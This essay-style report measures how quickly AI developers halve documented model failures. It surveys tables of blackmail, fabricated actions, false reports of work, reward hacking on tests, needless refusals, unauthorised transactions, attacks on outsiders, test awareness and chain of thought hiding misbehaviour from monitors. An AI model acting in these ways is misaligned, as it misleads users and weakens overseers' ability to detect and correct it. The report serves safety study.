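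Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools and gives it access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. In an experiment with GPT-5.5, these additions raised how often a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

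The figure for Astra was 42.6%, so its simulation was somewhat easier to spot. Astra also mentioned being tested far more often in simulated coding tasks than the original models had in the real ones (9.6% against 0.76%). The original sessions came from several models, so this doesn't prove that the simulation caused the increase. Even so, the near-absence of such awareness in simulated chats may not extend to agents.

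### Failures that simulation can miss

Deployment simulation addresses the concern that a test is artificial well, and the concern that a model recognises it as a test only partly. It doesn't correct the graders' errors. The simulation and the check after release use the same graders, so any type of deception they miss will be absent from both sets of results, and the forecast will look accurate.

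The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. It generated one reply per conversation, so it could miss failures that build up as a user responds to the new model, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. Old conversations may also contain few requests that use a new model's abilities.

Independent checking is difficult because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't get real conversations. Estimates from the public WildChat collection, a weaker substitute, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data.

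Very rare failures are the hardest to detect. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including even one case. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, but this works only if somebody can guess which conversations are risky. The attacks on outsiders in July 2026 happened during unusual security exercises, not ordinary chats. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discussed the greater uncertainty these incidents had created. It cited that uncertainty in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

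## Whether the lag is shortening

If the published rates are accurate, developers have halved the rates of 16 of the 20 failures below, 11 of them in a single release. A ">" marks a failure whose rate has not yet been halved, and the number after it is the time from discovery to the last test.

| Failure | Discovery date | First measured reduction | Days | Releases | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
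| Prompt injection, new attacks | named 12 September 2022 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,452 | not countable | too early |
| Hostility, Bing Chat | 15 February 2023 | none measured | open | open | – |
| Hallucination, Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 133 | 1 | unknown |
| Laziness, GPT-4 Turbo | late 2023 | none measured | open | open | – |
| Needless refusals, Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 104 | 1 | unknown |
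| Hard-coding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 1 | held in one later model |
| Hacking impossible tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | none by Sonnet 4.5 | >217 | >2 | – |
| Fabricated actions, o3 | 16 April 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 113 | 1 | only with broken browsing tools |
| Hallucination, o3 | 16 April 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 113 | 1 | probably |
| Sycophancy, GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | GPT-5 main | 104 | 1 | unknown |
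| Blackmail, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 186 | 2 | yes |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5 Instant | 7 August 2025 | October 2025 update | 57 | 1 | unknown |
| Known prompt injections in connected tools, GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 29 | 1 | yes |
| Known prompt injections in search and function calls, GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 239 | 4 | test retired |
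| Deception in ordinary chats, GPT-5.1 | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 64 to 94 | 1 or 2 | held in one later model |
| False reports of work, GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 1 | too early |
| Overreach, GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 1 | too early |
| Attacks on outsiders, OpenAI models | 21 July 2026 | none by 28 September | >69 | >1 | – |
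| Attacks on outsiders, Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 1 | too early |

For the two kinds of known prompt injection, the lag starts at GPT-5.1's release because the failure class was already public by then. The result for o3's hallucinations is qualified with "probably" because it combines two sets of results. GPT-5 Thinking's share of false claims was 65% below o3's, and the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were about 1.4 and 0.7 times GPT-5's. If the prompts were similar enough, those rates were roughly 48% and 25% of o3's, both under half.

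The argument that developers are getting faster at correcting failures needs five premises:

1. The cases are similar enough to compare.
2. Nobody chose them because developers had fixed the failures.
3. Failures discovered later have shorter lags.
4. The lags are shorter because developers correct failures better, not because they release models more often.
5. The reductions last.

### Are the cases comparable?

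The lag is only loosely related to the year. OpenAI took 29 days to halve GPT-5.1's failures on known prompt injections in connected tools, but 239 days to halve its failures on those in search results and function calls. The model and starting date are the same, so the choice of test alone changed the lag eightfold, a larger difference than between any two years.

Test conditions matter as well. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on realistic office tasks with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default:

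| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 82% |
| Unauthorised transactions, default policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |
| Data leaks, default policy | 8.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| All misaligned outcomes, default policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

Under the policy most users have, OpenAI more than halved Sol's misaligned outcomes overall, but not its unauthorised transactions. Anyone concerned mainly with agents spending money without permission would have to count the case as unresolved.

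The fairest comparison in the table is between o3's fabricated actions and Sol's false reports of work. OpenAI developed both models, the failures are closely related, and both were measured with coding tasks and broken search or browsing tools. The lag fell from 113 days to 56. But each lag equals the time between model releases, from o3 to GPT-5 and from Sol to Astra, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI got better at correcting the failure or released models faster.

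### How cases get into the table

Developers publish most of the before-and-after failure rates needed to measure a reduction, and they decide which tests to keep reporting. OpenAI stopped reporting its missing-image test after GPT-5.2 did much worse on it. Well-known cases also tend to be ones where the developer had an improvement to announce.

Several failures are missing from the table because they lack such rates. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had largely dealt with this through the system prompt on claude.ai, and was working on a training fix for future releases. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the GPT-5.5 card on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz highlighted Apollo Research's finding that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, more often than earlier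 models.

The omissions don't all favour developers. According to the same review, GPT-5.5 caused about two-thirds fewer accidental data deletions than GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. The fall is large enough to count as a measured reduction, but the failure has no clear discovery date.

A better sample would start from a list of failures compiled by someone who didn't know which ones developers had fixed. Queen and Zou came close to this by choosing widely cited findings. Six of their eleven findings on sycophancy and deception (55%) had expired, whereas 80% of the failures in this report have a measured reduction. Selection may explain only part of this difference, because Queen and Zou used a stricter threshold, requiring the effect to shrink to a fifth of its original size.

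### Are later lags shorter?

They are so far. These medians leave out the prompt-injection case from 2022, and no case has a discovery date in 2024.

| Year of discovery | Reduced | Median lag of reduced cases | Open | Median with open cases included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 119 days | 2 | not calculable |
| 2025 | 10 | 96 days | 1 | 104 days |
| 2026 | 3 | 56 days | 1 | 56 days |

The 2026 figure is based on three reductions from only two releases, Astra and Mythos 5.1, so it amounts to about two independent observations. In 2025, 3 of 11 cases also had lags of 57 days or less. If lags had not changed since then, two cases drawn at random would both be that short about 7% of the time, which suggests that the lag is shortening but is far from proof.

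Leaving out failures that are still open also makes recent lags look shorter than they are. Suppose developers reduce half of all failures after 60 days and the other half after 240, so the true average is 150. Of the failures discovered 90 days ago, developers will have reduced only the 60-day half. Averaging only those gives a lag of 60 days, which makes correction look more than twice as fast as before when it hasn't changed.

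A survival curve can account for failures that are still open, meaning not yet reduced, only if the data include them. The 2026 data contain four cases, one of them open, and give a median of 56 days. Adding three more cases that stayed open past day 56 would raise the median above 56 days. Plausible candidates include the self-harm regressions in Mythos 5, the 29% rate of false completion claims in GPT-5.5 and Astra's increased searching for credentials.

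### Failures that developers find before launch

A developer that finds a failure before launch can handle it in three ways, and each affects the count differently.

Developers are probably fixing failures before release more often, and the table doesn't include those failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model, and it temporarily kept most staff from using Astra as a coding agent. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a log of new models, mentions reports that OpenAI cancelled a GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after concerns in internal testing, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed them. If the reports are right, users never encountered the problems testers found, so there is no lag to measure.

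If the developer describes the failure in the launch-day system card, the lag is measured from the earliest possible date, but the developer has already had time to work on a fix. For example, Anthropic had already made partial fixes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hard-coding when it published the model's system card.

The measured lag is zero when a developer first publishes a model's failure rate alongside a better model's lower rate. This happened with GPT-5.1's deception. It also happened with the tests for getting round a warning or an Auto-review refusal, where OpenAI published Sol's failure rates on the same day as Astra's much lower ones. Adding those two cases would cut the 2026 median from 56 days to 33, although Sol's users would have waited just as long for an improvement.

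Better testing before launch could make the published lag shorter or longer. It adds cases with a lag of zero, but it also removes the failures that are easiest to find and fix, and those that remain may take longer to reduce.

### How much comes from faster releases

Developers now replace their models more often. The table below gives the median number of days between a model and its successor in the same line, by the successor's release year. It covers OpenAI's fast chat, reasoning and Astra lines, and Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Mythos lines. For 2024 it includes the steps from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3 Opus.

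| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 137 days (2 gaps) | 97 days (7 gaps) | 75 days (8 gaps) |
| Anthropic | 108 days (3 gaps) | 118 days (6 gaps) | 70 days (11 gaps) |
| Both | 108 days (5 gaps) | 111 days (13 gaps) | 73 days (19 gaps) |

Most of the release dates for Anthropic's models come from *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru. Both companies' dates for September and October 2026 come from DemandSphere, and the date for GPT-6.2 comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The data exclude GPT-5.5 Instant because it lacks an exact date. They also exclude Anthropic's small Haiku models, which would change the 2026 median by less than two days.

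Other counts show releases speeding up more sharply. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven developers together and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. There were 23 more releases in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days. But a count across the whole industry also rises when more companies release models. Someone who uses one model has to wait for its successor, which typically took ten weeks in 2026.

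The effect on the lag is simple to work out. If a developer reduces a failure *k* releases after the affected model, the releases are *g* days apart, and somebody documents the failure *d* days after launch, then:

lag in days = *k* × *g* − *d*

If *k* is always 1 and *d* is always 20 days, the lag is 111 − 20 = 91 days with the median gap of 2025 and 73 − 20 = 53 days with the median gap of 2026. That is a fall of 42% without any change in how well developers correct failures. The lag in the table fell by 46%, from 104 days to 56, so faster releases could explain nearly all of the fall.

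Counting the lag in releases removes this effect but creates another problem. A failure that the developer reduces at the first opportunity has a lag of one release, which is the minimum unless the developer announces the failure together with the fix. The median was already one release in 2023 and still is, so it would not show any further improvement.

If developers were getting better at correction, they should also reduce a larger share of failures in the first release after the affected model. They did so in 7 of 11 cases from 2025 and 3 of 4 from 2026, but this small rise would have been a fall if one of the three failures reduced in 2026 had not been. The reductions should also be getting larger, and they aren't clearly doing so. In OpenAI's tests, rates of fabricated actions fell by 64% to 90% from o3 to GPT-5, excluding the less closely related test of abstention, and rates of false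 reports fell by about 75% and 90% from Sol to Astra.

Even so, keeping up with a faster release schedule is an achievement. Developers now have about a third less time between releases, but they still usually halve a failure in the next one. If a correction always took 100 days of work, it would not fit in a 73-day gap, and the lag would have risen to two releases.

Researchers who study AI capabilities face the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". One of its remedies is to draw a straight line between successive record scores instead of treating progress as a series of jumps, and its main conclusions about capabilities hold up either way. The same method can estimate when a failure rate would have halved if it had fallen steadily:

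estimated halving time = lag × 50% / total fall

This correction gives a lag of 88 days (113 × 50/64) for o3's deception on coding tasks and 37 days (56 × 50/75) for Sol's, so the lag is still shorter for Sol after this correction too.

Users get the whole correction on the day a new model comes out, so the failure rate drops at each release rather than falling steadily in between. OpenAI had a version of its fix for o3 working in codex-1 within 30 days of Transluce's report, but people using o3 in ChatGPT waited 113 days for GPT-5. For up to 83 of those days, they were waiting for the next model rather than for a way to fix the problem. When a fix is held up by the release schedule, more frequent releases shorten the lag even if the research goes no faster.

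Release counts are also becoming less meaningful. According to DemandSphere, GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, too soon for OpenAI to have corrected anything users reported in between. OpenAI also revises models without giving them a new number. Its safety page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### Do the reductions last?

The reductions clearly lasted in only two cases, Claude's blackmail and known prompt injections in connected tools. The reduction in o3's hallucinations probably lasted too. The reduction in o3's fabricated actions lasted on one test but not on two others. Two more reductions have held in one later model, and for the other ten it is too early to tell or the results are missing.

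A reduction can partly reverse in a later model, even if most of it lasts. thezvi reports that GPT-5.5 blocked 96.3% of the known prompt injections in OpenAI's test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4. Its failure rate was therefore 3.7%, about 18 times GPT-5.4's 0.2% but still 89% below GPT-5.1's. OpenAI later published a failure rate for GPT-5.5 that rounds to zero, possibly because it tested a more recent snapshot of the model.

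Requiring a reduction to hold for two more releases also becomes a weaker test as releases speed up. At the median gap between releases, two releases took 222 days in 2025 and 146 days in 2026, so a failure has less time to come back before the reduction counts as lasting.

Some failures seem to return years later. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it stopped before finishing a task or got stuck in unproductive loops (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI thinks some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. Stopping early closely resembles what users called laziness in GPT-4 Turbo three years before, but neither complaint comes with a failure rate.

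### Reading 1: correction is speeding up

OpenAI comes closest to holding the view that the lag is shortening, although it has claimed that its models are better aligned, not that it corrects them faster. The OpenAI safety overview calls Astra "a significant step forward in model alignment". The best evidence for the view comes from Sol. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 card that misaligned actions had increased, and said that reducing them was a major focus of research involving its safety, alignment and post-training teams. Within 56 days of Sol's general release, it had a model with about half as many severe flags.

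AI could also plausibly help developers correct failures faster. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School argued in June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even slightly, the companies that benefit should release products faster, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the idea on major releases since 2023. Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek showed no steady acceleration. SwiftAlerts suggests that engineers at the two leading companies use each model to build the tools that produce the next one. They could also use the models to write safety tests, generate training examples and check transcripts.

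SwiftAlerts draws only cautious conclusions from this. More money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern. The count also measures releases, not corrections, so it fits the next interpretation just as well.

If developers are correcting failures faster, the lag in days should keep falling even when the gaps between releases stop shrinking. Developers should also reduce more failures by updating existing models between numbered releases, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance in October 2025. That is the only case in the table where the measured reduction came from an update to the same model.

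### Reading 2: the lag is still one release

On this reading, developers correct failures about as well as they did in 2023, but users get the corrections sooner because new models are released more often. Epoch AI makes the equivalent point about capabilities in its warning about release cadence. Mollick and SwiftAlerts provide the evidence that releases have accelerated, though neither applies it to failures.

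This account of the fall in days needs the fewest assumptions. It explains why the lags for o3 and Sol matched the gaps before their successors, and why the median has stayed at one release throughout. It is less convincing as a complete account because it assumes a correction will be ready however soon the next release comes. At some point the gap must become too short to find the cause, build the training and test the result.

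If this reading is right, lags can be predicted from release dates. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, and its median gap between releases this year is 75 days. The failures it disclosed in the GPT-6.2 card, such as leaving out known obstacles when reporting on work, should therefore halve around the end of January 2027. Anthropic's median gap is 70 days, so failures disclosed for Claude Mythos 5.2 should halve around mid-January. If either company slows its releases, its lags should lengthen by about the same proportion.

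### Reading 3: the first reduction is the wrong thing to time

Mowshowitz has made this case most persistently among outside critics. In his review of GPT-5.5, he accepted that some failures had become rarer, but called the increase in misaligned agentic actions "backsliding". He also doubted that OpenAI's tests would catch a kind of misbehaviour nobody was looking for. The next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave him some support, as it overreached more than GPT-5.5 and lost some of the progress on avoiding destructive changes. Mowshowitz says that Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, also called Sol's misaligned behaviour in coding concerning.

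Anthropic's own experience with blackmail by its models supports the same view. Timing the first reduction would have favored Sonnet 4.5's narrow fix over the broader one in Opus 4.5 because it came 56 days earlier.

The main objection is that reducing a failure still helps users even if the failure later returns. People who used GPT-5 instead of o3 encountered fewer fabricated actions for the three months before GPT-5.1 came out. New failures also arise partly because models gain new abilities. GPT-4 Turbo could hardly have attacked an outside company during a security test, so finding that behaviour in 2026 doesn't show that developers have become worse at correcting failures.

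If this reading is right, the next system cards will show lower rates of the failures developers already know about and at least one failure that is new or has come back. GPT-6.2 fits the second prediction so far, since it got worse at reporting obstacles and resisting jailbreaks.

The lag could also become more misleading, because it leaves out the time before a failure is discovered. Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, and OpenAI warns that if this continues, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current monitors. Failures would then take longer to discover. If one went unnoticed for 150 days and the developer halved it 40 days after somebody reported it, the published lag would be 40 days, among the shortest in the table, although users had lived with the failure for 190 days.
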